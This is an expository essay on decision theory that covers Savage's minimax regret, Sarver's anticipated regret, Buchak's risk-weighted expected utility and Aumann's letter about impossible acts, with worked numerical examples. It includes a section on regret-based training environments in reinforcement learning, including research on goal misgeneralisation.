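Savage's own regret rule, which dates from 1951, uses no probabilities. For each state, the agent finds the best payoff that any act on the menu would give and subtracts what her act gives. She then chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, write the quantity to be minimised, for an act a on a menu M, as

max over states s of [ max over acts a′ in M of U(a′, s) − U(a, s) ].

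Suppose the market trader can stock ice cream (f) or umbrellas (g). She may also be able to borrow money to fill a van with umbrellas (h), which would ruin her on a dry day.

| Act | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Largest regret with f and g on the menu | Largest regret with h added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: ice cream | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| g: umbrellas | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| h: a van of umbrellas | −10 | 7 | – | 16 |

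With only f and g available, she chooses f. Adding h raises the best wet-day payoff from 5 to 7. This increases the largest regret from f but leaves the largest regret from g, which occurs on dry days, unchanged. She now chooses g, even though h ranks far below both f and g.

Adding h still changes her choice if she can choose at random, but by less. If she can toss a weighted coin and judges the result by its expected regret in each state, she stocks ice cream with probability 6/11 when the menu is f and g. When h is added, the probability falls to 4/11, even though she still never chooses h.

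The condition she violates is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an act to the menu should not change the ranking of the acts already on it. (Amartya Sen gave everyday examples in which violating such conditions looks sensible.) John Milnor characterised the minimax regret rule by a set of axioms in 1954, and the economist Jörg Stoye did so again in 2011. The axioms that Gulko and Leung take over from Stoye include several that expected utility also satisfies. On any fixed menu the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it respects dominance in the weak sense that an act at least as good in every state never ranks lower. The distinctive axioms require, roughly, that:

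- no state counts as more likely than another, and splitting a state into two with the same payoffs changes nothing;
- the agent never dislikes a random mixture of two acts she finds equally good;
- mixing every act on the menu with the same further act, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking unchanged;
- adding an act leaves the ranking unchanged if the new act is not the best in any state.

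The third of these is a form of independence, and the fourth is what remains of the menu condition.

Unlike minimax regret, Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the act with the best worst payoff, ranks any two acts the same way whatever else is on the menu, but it violates independence. Maximin prefers a sure 2 to an act that pays 6 in the first state and 1 in the second. Mixing each of them half and half with an act that pays 0 in the first state and 10 in the second gives (1, 6) and (3, 5.5), and maximin now prefers the second. Minimax regret prefers the second act both before and after mixing, because the mixing halves every regret. So a critic who calls minimax regret incoherent for depending on the menu has to either explain why that is worse than violating independence or insist that the agent use probabilities, which would allow it to satisfy both conditions.

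Under the remaining menu condition, adding a dominated act doesn't change the choice. Someone deciding how to spend $10 on lottery tickets need not consider burning the money. Real people don't always meet this condition. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung recount, 36 per cent of 106 subjects preferred a good pen to $6. When the experimenters offered 115 other subjects the same choice plus an ugly pen, 46 per cent chose the good pen and 2 per cent the ugly one. Minimax regret can't explain that shift, so Gulko and Leung propose a rule that maximises the margin above the worst available payoff.

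An act that is best in just one state does matter, so the trader's choice between two modest orders depends on whether she could have filled the van, even though she would never place that order. If the wholesaler had only a small stock of umbrellas, or if he had plenty but no bank would lend her the money, h was never available and she should choose f.

A dealer could exploit this without selling h. Suppose she holds f and he makes h available. She will pay 0.4 units of utility to exchange f for g, because this reduces her largest regret from 7 to 6.4. He then withdraws h and offers f back for another 0.4. Her largest regret is now 5.6 if she keeps g and 5.4 if she returns to f, so she pays again. She ends up with f again, but has lost 0.8 units of utility. As with the three tickets, she can protect herself by continuing to count an option after it is withdrawn, because she would then keep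 g.

Counting every act as available would not solve the problem. Suppose the trader compares her act with every function from states to outcomes (the whole rectangular field). The best outcome in the table is worth 7, and the field includes the constant act that gives it in both kinds of weather. Her regret in each state is then 7 minus her payoff, so minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the worst payoff. Savage's rule therefore ranks her acts as Wald's does, and she is indifferent between f and g. Impossible acts cause trouble in the standard theorems because the agent has to rank them, but they cause trouble for an agent who minimises regret even if she never ranks them, because they change the standard by which she judges the acts she can perform.

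### Preferring a shorter menu

In both of these theories, regret changes what the agent picks. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver 2008) describes an agent whose regret affects only which menu she prefers. She chooses a menu, then an item from it, and afterwards learns her tastes and regrets not having chosen the item on the menu that suits them best. Her regret is K times the difference in utility between that item and the one she chose, where K measures how strongly she feels regret. The value of a menu is the highest expected utility minus expected regret that any of its items gives her.

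Sarver's example is a diner who wants to reserve a table but doesn't know whether she will be in the mood for beef or chicken.

| Dish | Utility in a beef mood (probability ½) | Utility in a chicken mood (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 |

A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to her, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5. At a restaurant that serves both, she orders the beef and, half the time, regrets missing 2 units of utility, so that restaurant is worth 3 − K. She prefers the beef-only restaurant to the one that serves both whenever K is positive. If K is greater than 0.5, she even prefers the chicken-only restaurant to the one that serves both, although she would order beef there.

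Yet her choice of dish is exactly what it would be if she felt no regret. Sarver's formula for the value of a menu A can be rearranged as

V(A) = (1 + K)·(highest expected utility of any item in A) − K·(expected utility of the best item in each state).

The second term depends on the menu but not on what she orders from it, so the dish with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret. Likewise, if dry and wet weather are equally likely and regret is proportional to the shortfall, the trader chooses f over g whether or not h is available, because f has an expected utility of 3 and g has 2.5. Regret therefore makes a choice depend on the menu only if larger regrets count more than proportionally, as they do under a convex Q or when only the largest regret matters.

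Sarver proves that an agent has preferences of this kind exactly when her ranking of menus satisfies four axioms. Three are adapted from expected utility theory and require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to be continuous, and to satisfy independence when menus are mixed. The fourth, dominance, says that if the agent would rather be committed to p than to q, then adding q to a menu that already contains p never makes the menu better. An agent without regret would be indifferent to the addition, but Sarver's agent may dislike it because q could turn out to be what she would have wanted.

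We can observe all this because diners can choose between restaurants. It is hard to call the diner incoherent merely for paying to have the chicken taken off the menu. She loses an item she would not have ordered and avoids regret she would otherwise have felt, so the change is not worth paying for only if that regret should not count as part of what happens to her. One might object that she could also regret having booked the wrong restaurant. Sarver replies that his formula can represent the extra regret from choosing within a menu, on top of any regret about the choice of menu.

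### Minimax regret in training

Researchers in artificial intelligence have also used Savage's rule to decide what to train an agent on. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy (a rule for acting on what it observes) that earns as much reward as possible. Designers often train the program on many versions of a task, such as mazes with different layouts, hoping that it will cope with versions it has never seen, and they have to decide which versions to use.

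Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compare three answers, each of which corresponds to a classical rule for decisions without probabilities. Drawing mazes at random treats them all as equally likely, as Laplace recommended. Having an adversary build the mazes in which the agent scores worst corresponds to Wald's maximin, but the adversary soon learns to wall off the goal, and an agent cannot learn anything from a maze that nobody can solve. Their own method follows Savage. It trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes, and estimates regret as

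regret = antagonist's score − first agent's score.

The adversary's reward is this difference. Both agents get nothing in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets nothing for building one. The adversary does best by building mazes that the antagonist can solve and the first agent can't yet, and these mazes get harder as the first agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the first agent's policy minimises its maximum regret.

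In Labyrinth, a maze designed by people, agents trained by the regret method succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent for agents trained by the maximin method and none for those trained on random mazes. In a harder human-designed maze, the regret-trained agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none. The choice of comparison seems to explain much of the difference. The maximin method chooses mazes that minimise the agent's score, which is the same as maximising its shortfall from a perfect score, even in mazes where no policy could get one. The regret method measures the shortfall from a score that some policy actually achieves.

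In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to goal misgeneralisation, a safety problem in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. The error shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

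Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average compared with a perfect one, so training that stops within 0.01 of the highest average reward may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly. An adversary that maximises regret would instead give the mouse only mazes in which the cheese is outside the corner. They also prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret comes within ε of the best expected reward under every distribution of mazes.

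The second result depends on what the agent can see. The trader's regret in the table is her shortfall from a payoff of 6 on a dry day and 7 on a wet one. No act gives her both payoffs, so to get them she would have to know the weather when she ordered. The simulated mouse sees the whole maze before it moves, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero.

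If an agent cannot tell which maze it is in, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that once the agent's regret is as low as it can go in the worst mazes, the adversary keeps choosing those mazes, and the agent stops learning even though it could still improve in others. They propose a refined objective and an algorithm that lets the agent keep learning in such cases.

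Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments on three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of telltale mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and included shares of zero and 100 per cent for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 telltale mazes.

| Task | Usual training maze | Telltale maze | Mistaken goal | Share of telltale mazes needed with random training |
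|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, needed or not | About 10% |

Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes pursued the mistaken goal at shares below those in the last column. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer telltale mazes. In the corner task, they all generalised correctly at a share of 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The simpler method stores mazes where estimated regret is high and trains on those. ACCEL, the more flexible method, also makes small changes to the stored mazes. When ACCEL knew the highest achievable score in each maze, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share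 tested.

Finding that score required a separate program that solved each maze exactly. Without that program, the researchers compared the agent's current average with the highest score it had achieved in that maze. This worked badly for keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than random training. The agent seldom collected chests quickly by chance in a maze with only three of them, so its best past score was probably well below what was possible, which made its regret look small. A benchmark that is too easy can make the adversary overlook useful mazes, just as one that no policy can reach makes it choose hopeless ones.

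The adversary also has to be able to find the telltale mazes. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could move walls but not the cheese, and the regret-based methods could not recover if the training mazes included no telltale ones. In further tests, the researchers allowed changes that could create telltale mazes, and ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even from that starting point. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. These small, artificial tasks give better evidence for the mechanism than for how well it would work in a large system.

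### Measuring regret and minding it

None of these mice takes regret into account when choosing, but learning theorists have long used the word "regret" for a measure of performance. If one slot machine pays 60 pence a play on average and another pays 50, a program that plays the worse machine 100 times in 1,000 has an expected regret of £10. Analysts use this figure to compare learning methods, and the program may have no access to it. A program that maximises its expected winnings also minimises its expected regret, because its choices don't affect how much the best machine pays on average.

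Even in the method of Dennis and colleagues, where the first agent's reward is minus its regret, the first agent cannot affect the antagonist's score in a given maze. The first agent therefore does best by scoring as highly as it can, just as Sarver's diner does best by ordering the dish with the highest expected utility. So the objections that regretful choosers choose in cycles or respond to options they would never take do not apply to an agent merely because its designers used regret to select its training mazes.

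They could apply if the designers rewarded it differently. Suppose an agent has to choose among the trader's acts, dry and wet weather are equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the shortfall from the best available act for that weather. With only f and g available, the average penalty is 12.5 for f and 18 for g, so the agent chooses f. When h is also available, the averages rise to 24.5 for f and 20 for g, so the agent switches to g. The designers therefore have to specify whether h counts as available as part of this agent's objective.

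## Buchak's gambler, who weights outcomes by rank

Lara Buchak's gambler judges an act by its own possible outcomes, giving each a weight that depends on its rank from worst to best. Unlike a regretful chooser, she ignores what the other acts would have paid, so adding an option never changes how she orders the existing ones. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that a rational agent may choose this way and that expected utility theory is wrong to forbid it.

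### The worst outcome plus weighted improvements

Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The gambler is sure of at least $1. She has a one-in-two chance of getting at least $1 more, and a one-in-four chance of getting $2 beyond that. If she values dollars at face value, the expected utility is 1 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 2, the ordinary average reached by another route. Buchak's change is to apply a function r to each of these probabilities. Number the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of an act is then

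REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is convex, an extra percentage point of probability counts for more when the improvement is already likelier, and the gambler is averse to risk. Buchak's standard example is r(p) = p², which gives the gamble above a value of 1 + ¼·1 + (1/16)·2 = 1.375. With this r, the value of an act is the average result of the worse of two independent tries at it, because if one try reaches a given level with probability p, both do with probability p².

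A market trader with this r and linear utility values the ice cream at 0 + ¼·100 = £25, as did the traders with the square-root curve and the standard-deviation penalty, so she too rents out the pitch for £36. But she accepts the free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £10, which she values at 10 pence. Raising the chance of a good outcome never lowers an act's value, and always raises it if r is strictly increasing.

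The trader's rule of averaging the worst 80 per cent of cases is a special case of Buchak's theory, in which r is zero up to a probability of 0.2 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Because r is flat up to 0.2, an agent who follows this rule can be indifferent between an act and one that dominates it. Maximin is the extreme case, in which r is zero for every probability below 1.

The gambler violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose the rent for the stall is £30 and the probabilities of dry, wet and snow are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If snow brings nothing whichever she chooses, ice cream is worth £16 to her and letting the pitch £19.20, so she lets the pitch. If the council promises her £500 for snow either way, the values become £52 and £48.80, and she switches to ice cream. At a rent of £36 she would let the pitch in both cases. Like the earlier traders, she could actually face the choice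 with or without the council's promise.

### The Allais choices

Buchak's theory permits the pattern of choices that Allais used against expected utility theory in 1953. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a ticket with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people take the sure million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

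Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The sure million is worth 1. The ticket offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of improving on that to $5 million, so it is worth 0.99²·1 + 0.10²·1 = 0.9901. In the other choice, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11²·1 = 0.0121 and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.10²·2 = 0.02. The gambler therefore makes the usual choices, taking the sure million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the chance of $5 million both times, since 1.09 is more than 1 and 0.20 is more than 0.11.

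The numbers are not specially chosen. Write d for the extra utility of the top prize over the middle one. Taking the sure million requires

1 − r(0.99) > r(0.10)·d,

and taking the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires

r(0.10)·d > r(0.11) − r(0.10).

So r must rise more between 0.99 and 1 than between 0.10 and 0.11. Under expected utility, both rises are 0.01, so no value of d works. With r(p) = p², the rises are 0.0199 and 0.0021, so any d between 0.21 and 1.99 works.

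The same r avoids Rabin's problem of scale. A gambler with this r and linear utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

### A way of pursuing ends

Decision theory is meant to describe how someone takes the means to her ends. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities don't fully determine how she does this. Two people may assign the same utility to each sum of money and agree about every probability, yet disagree about whether a good chance of a moderate sum is a better way to pursue money than a small chance of a fortune. Expected utility theory holds that there is only one correct way to weigh these chances, but Buchak thinks each person may choose her own, as she chooses what to want.

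On this account, r describes how the gambler goes about getting money, and is neither a belief nor a desire. She does not want low risk in addition to money, and she does not think the worst outcome more likely because it is the worst. Suppose she would rather receive the better of two prizes on a dry day than on a wet one. Strong Comparative Probability, one of Buchak's axioms, requires her to have the same preference for every pair of prizes, whatever the act pays in other states. Her bets therefore reveal one fixed set of probabilities.

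Her choices alone can't quite exclude the pessimistic reading. When r is convex, the formula ranks acts exactly as if she assessed each one by the probability distribution, from some fixed set, that is least favourable to it. Buchak's interpretation has the advantage of giving the gambler a single opinion about the weather, which is the one she bets on.

An expected utility theorist may object that the gambler values the same money inconsistently. Buchak compares four pairs of gambles on a coin. In each row of the table, the first gamble pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails than the second. The values assume linear utility and r(½) = ⅓.

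| First gamble (heads, tails) | Second gamble (heads, tails) | Value of first | Value of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | $0, $170 | 56.67 | 56.67 |
| $110, $150 | $100, $170 | 123.33 | 123.33 |
| $10, $50 | $0, $70 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| $110, $50 | $100, $70 | 70 | 80 |

Under expected utility theory, anyone who is indifferent in the first three rows must also be indifferent in the fourth. This follows from Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, the axiom that if two improvements compensate for the same loss in one pair of gambles, they must do so in every pair. Buchak replies that the extra $10 raises the worse side of the gamble in the first three rows and the better side in the fourth. She compares this with thinking it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round. Her own axiom, Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, requires consistency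 only among acts that rank the events in the same order from worse to better.

One weakness of the comparison with fairness is that rich and poor people exist together and each has a claim, whereas only one side of the coin lands up. But that doesn't refute Buchak, because the question is how the gambler should weigh the possibilities when she has to choose, which is before the coin lands.

### Writing the gamble into the outcome

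The obvious way to keep expected utility theory is to move the gambler's weights into the outcomes. "$5 million" becomes "$5 million from this gamble", and its utility may differ from one gamble to another. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak objects that if the new utilities are unconstrained, the gambler's choices fit any number of utility functions and any probabilities, so we learn nothing about the gambler from the theory. Buchak thought that enough constraints to prevent this would leave no consistent assignment of utilities.

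Her example is an act with outcomes of utility 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 4.14. An ordinary expectation gives the same value if each utility is first multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's rank-based weight to its probability. These ratios are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, so the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4.

The method fails when two different outcomes are equally good, because the new utilities depend on how the two are ordered and nothing about the act determines that order. For example, the middle outcome could be split into two, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a utility of 5 each. If the likelier one comes first in the order, its new utility is 6 and the other's is 4.5. If it comes second, its new utility is 5 and the other's is 6.5.

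Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His solution to this difficulty is to treat all the equally good outcomes of an act together, so that both halves of the middle outcome get 5.5. Buchak accepts that this assignment is consistent. Her new objection is that the numbers no longer order the outcomes in a meaningful way. A utility scale has no natural zero, so subtracting 3 or 5 from every utility should change nothing, and it does leave the gambler's ranking of acts unchanged. But Pettigrew's utilities change order:

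| Starting utilities | New utility of the worst outcome | New utility of the middle outcomes | New utility of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best outcome ranks last on one scale and first on another. So if there is a fact about how the gambler ranks these finer outcomes, Pettigrew's numbers can't represent it.

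It is doubtful that there is such a fact, because of the problem of impossible acts. "The best outcome of this gamble" can occur only as part of this gamble, which gives something else in other states, so a constant act that gave this outcome in every state would be contradictory. Pettigrew could therefore say that nobody has a preference for such an outcome on its own. But then his utilities describe only the ranking of whole acts, which Buchak's theory had already supplied. Her theory also divides that ranking into parts we can recognise: what the agent wants, what she believes and how much weight she gives to the worse cases.

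Pettigrew also argues that expected utilities estimate what an act will turn out to be worth better than the gambler's values do. Suppose one bet pays 100 units on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and declining both gives 50. The gambler values them at 25, 25 and 50, while an expected utility maximiser values all three at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the gambler's squared errors add up to 6,250 and the maximiser's to 5,000. Buchak answers that the gambler does not choose a dominated act, since she declines both bets, and that she has no reason to treat all errors alike when she cares more about getting the bad cases right. Pettigrew's argument depends heavily on the choice of measure, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared error. But Buchak concedes that on her theory the value of an act is not an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth.

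### Plans, and decisions that resist simplification

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that preferences like the gambler's can lead her to adopt a plan that does worse in every state than another plan available to her. In the Allais case, suppose that before the draw someone offers to tell the gambler whether it will fall in the 11 per cent of cases where the sure million and the ticket differ, and adds a gift worth 0.005 units of utility for listening. If it does fall there, she will choose between a sure million, worth 1 to her, and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, worth 2·(10/11)² ≈ 1.65, and she will gamble. Because she foresees this, she treats listening as equivalent to having the ticket and the gift, which are together worth 0.9951. She therefore refuses the information and the gift and keeps the plain million, although she could have had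 both the million and the gift by listening and then not gambling.

Buchak's reply depends on what counts as an option. If an agent is a succession of selves who each choose for themselves, no self can choose "listen, then take the million", because the first self can't control the second. The selves are like two people who each act reasonably but end up with a result neither wanted. If the agent is a single person who can make a plan and keep to it, she will choose the better plan and carry it out. In both cases, Buchak says, the agent has not irrationally chosen a dominated option.

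This is a narrower sense of "available" than the one that would excuse someone from ranking impossible acts. Only the gambler's own later preference would stop her from listening and then taking the million, and a critic may reasonably think that this preference is what needs defending. The second half of Buchak's reply seems better, though it requires that the gambler can keep to a plan she no longer wants to follow.

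Briggs's other complaint is practical. Someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. The six possibilities have these utilities, and not buying has a utility of 0.

| | Topping with E212 | Topping without E212 | No topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

An expected utility maximiser can replace each row, or each column, with its average and ignore the individual outcomes. Briggs argues that Buchak's gambler can't, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all the others.

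Buchak shows that this is only partly true. Every cursed outcome is worse than every outcome without the curse, so the gambler can assess the two rows separately. If the six possibilities are equally likely and r(p) = p², the cursed row contributes about −32.4 to the total and the other row about 3.5. Changes within one row do not affect the other's contribution, provided that the probability of a curse stays the same and the rows do not overlap. But the gambler can't separate yogurts with a topping from those without. If the utility of an uncursed yogurt with no topping falls from 15 to 5, the contribution of the yogurts with a topping falls from about −18.9 to −19.4, because the outcome worth 10 has moved up a rank and lost weight. Buchak grants that simplifying is harder for the gambler, but suggests that the divisions the gambler can use are the natural ones, since a buyer should worry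 about the curse first.

That answer is reasonable for frozen yogurt but weaker for decisions that recur. When the trader considers one Saturday, she rents out her pitch for £36 because she values selling ice cream at only £25. Over 100 independent Saturdays, ice cream earns £5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £500. If she considers them together, she values that total at about £4,718, the average of the worse of two tries, which is well above the £3,600 she would collect in rent. So she would sell ice cream every week if she decided for the whole season, and never if she decided week by week. A trader who maximised expected utility with linear utility would sell ice cream in both cases. Buchak's gambler therefore has to know which choices to group into one decision, and r does not specify this.

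### An alternative that permits coin tosses

The gambler also dislikes leaving a choice to chance. She is indifferent between a sure £25 and the ice cream. If a coin decides which of them she gets, she has a 75 per cent chance of at least £25 and a 25 per cent chance of £100. She values this at 0.75²·25 + 0.25²·75 = £18.75. This violates Betweenness, the condition that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to randomising between them. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, call Betweenness a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked, and defend a theory that satisfies it.

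In the theory they defend, weighted-linear utility, each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility. The value of an act is the weighted average

V(A) = [p₁·w(x₁)·u(x₁) + p₂·w(x₂)·u(x₂) + …] / [p₁·w(x₁) + p₂·w(x₂) + …].

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes larger weights, but an outcome's weight depends on the outcome itself, not on its rank. Betweenness follows because tossing a coin between two acts averages their numerators and averages their denominators, so if both fractions equal v, the combined fraction does too.

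The theory still permits the Allais choices and so violates independence. For example, we can keep the utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and give "nothing" a weight of 12 and each prize a weight of 1. In the first choice, the sure million is then worth 1 and the ticket about 0.98. In the second, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth about 0.010 and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million about 0.018. The weights need some restriction, because if they fall too fast as prizes grow, a larger prize can lower the value of an act, as it did for the investor who penalised variance.

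Another advantage of attaching weights to outcomes, according to Williamson and Bottomley, is that the weights can make an agent more cautious when more is at stake. Buchak's r depends only on probabilities, so it treats a coin toss for loose change the same as one for millions.

Anyone with a coin can test Betweenness, so Buchak's gambler can't object that it involves impossible acts. She can reply that the coin toss creates a new gamble with its own worst case, which she is entitled to dislike. Someone who accepted her answer about the four coin gambles has little reason to reject this one, though finding Betweenness obvious is a reason to doubt both answers.

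### The acts in Buchak's theorem

If the gambler knows her utilities, probabilities and r, she can use Buchak's formula on any menu. But like von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, Buchak also wants to derive these from preferences. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, they fit exactly one probability function and one r, along with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Her theorem combines a result of Köbberling and Wakker (the decision theorists Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker) with an earlier one that Mark Machina proved with David Schmeidler.

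Buchak follows Savage in deciding which acts the agent must rank. Her first axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of acts, and the acts include every function from states to outcomes that takes finitely many values. She also wants outcomes to include every feature of the world that the agent cares about, so some of these acts are impossible, like Savage's fine omelet made with a rotten egg.

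Buchak's theory also depends on constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. She defines one outcome as better than another when the agent prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second. The theory needs this ordering to rank the outcomes within an act, and her tradeoff axiom needs it to determine which acts put the events in the same order.

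Restricting the tradeoff axiom does not reduce the number of acts required, because the axiom limits which preferences have to agree with one another, and the agent still has to rank every act. Köbberling and Wakker use Savage's model too, although they also state its basic definitions for subsets of the acts. Considering only acts that order the events in one particular way would not remove the constant acts either. A gamble that pays $70 on both heads and tails is compatible with either order of the two events, so it belongs to the set of acts for each order.

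A reviewer of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts an "implausibly rich space of acts" among the weaknesses Buchak's theorem inherits from Savage. The reviewer adds that any version of expected utility theory based on a theorem like Savage's has the same weakness, and leaves open whether Frank Ramsey's or Richard Jeffrey's methods could provide different foundations for Buchak's rule. Someone who thinks that utilities and probabilities exist independently of preferences can do without the theorem, but for someone who thinks preferences are all there is to go on, replacing expected utility with Buchak's rule does not remove the impossible acts.

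## Aumann's letter to Savage about acts nobody could perform

Buchak took her rich set of acts from Savage's 1954 theorem, and critics who call objectives like hers incoherent often rely on the same theorem. Its proof uses acts that nobody could perform. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a case where this seemed to matter, and Savage replied that he could accept such acts.

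### What the theorem delivers

Savage starts with only an agent's preferences among acts. His theorem shows that if these preferences satisfy his postulates, we can assign a probability to every event (a set of states) and a utility to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. If no such numbers fit an agent's preferences, the agent must violate a postulate or fail to rank some of the acts.

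Like Buchak's theory, the proof ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences among constant acts. It then uses bets to compare probabilities. If she prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if the home team wins, she thinks rain is more probable. One of Savage's postulates requires her to make the same choice if the prize is £1,000.

To turn these comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes the agent can divide the states as finely as she likes. For instance, ten tosses of a fair coin can come out in 1,024 ways, and if she thinks rain is about as probable as some set of 307 of them, her probability for rain is about 0.3. The last step is to assign utilities, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. If she is indifferent between the constant act that gives some other outcome and an act that gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise, that other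 outcome has a utility of 0.7.

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) points out that two constant acts are enough to derive the probabilities. Savage needs a constant act for every outcome only to measure utility. He also assumes that the agent can paste acts together, following one act if an event occurs and another if it doesn't. For example, a bet that pays £10 if it rains is the constant act "£10" pasted to the constant act "nothing". Repeatedly pasting constant acts together produces every act with finitely many outcomes, so these two assumptions yield most of the rectangular field.

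Even in a small example, the field of acts is much larger than the menu of available ones. A traveller can fly to a nearby city, take the train or stay at home.

| Act | Planes and trains run | Only trains run | Nothing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Arrive by plane | Stranded | Stranded |
| Take the train | Arrive by train | Arrive by train | Stranded |
| Stay at home | At home | At home | At home |

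There are three states and four outcomes, so there are 4·4·4 = 64 acts, each assigning an outcome to every state. The traveller can perform three of them. Since she can arrive by plane only in the first state and by train only in the first two, at most 4·3·2 = 24 acts give a possible outcome in every state. The other 40 have her arriving on a plane or train that isn't running. They include two of the four constant acts, "arrive by plane whatever happens" and "arrive by train whatever happens".

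### The husband's bet

The exchange began with Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987 as an appendix to his chapter *Decision theory with moral hazard and statedependent preferences*. *States of nature and the nature of states* (Karni, 2017) recounts Aumann's example of a man who loves his wife so much that life without her would be less worth living. She falls ill and needs a routine but dangerous operation to survive. The husband can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think each bet has an even chance of winning and still prefer to bet on her survival, because winning $100 after her death would be "somehow worthless".

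Suppose $100 is worth 100 units to him if she lives and nothing if she dies, and let p be his probability that she lives. The bet on her survival adds 100p to his expected utility. The bet on the coin adds only 50p, because he enjoys the money only if the coin lands heads and she lives. He therefore prefers to bet on her survival even if he thinks she has only a one in a hundred chance of living. If we inferred his beliefs from his bets, as Savage does in his proof, we would conclude that he thinks she is more likely to live than the coin is to land heads.

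One could reply that "$100" is not a full description of what the husband gets. Savage had already argued this way in his 1954 book, with an example that Gaifman and Liu discuss. A woman going on a picnic must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before she knows whether there will be water nearby. Savage used outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends, and did not count owning a bathing suit as an outcome because its value depends on where the picnic is.

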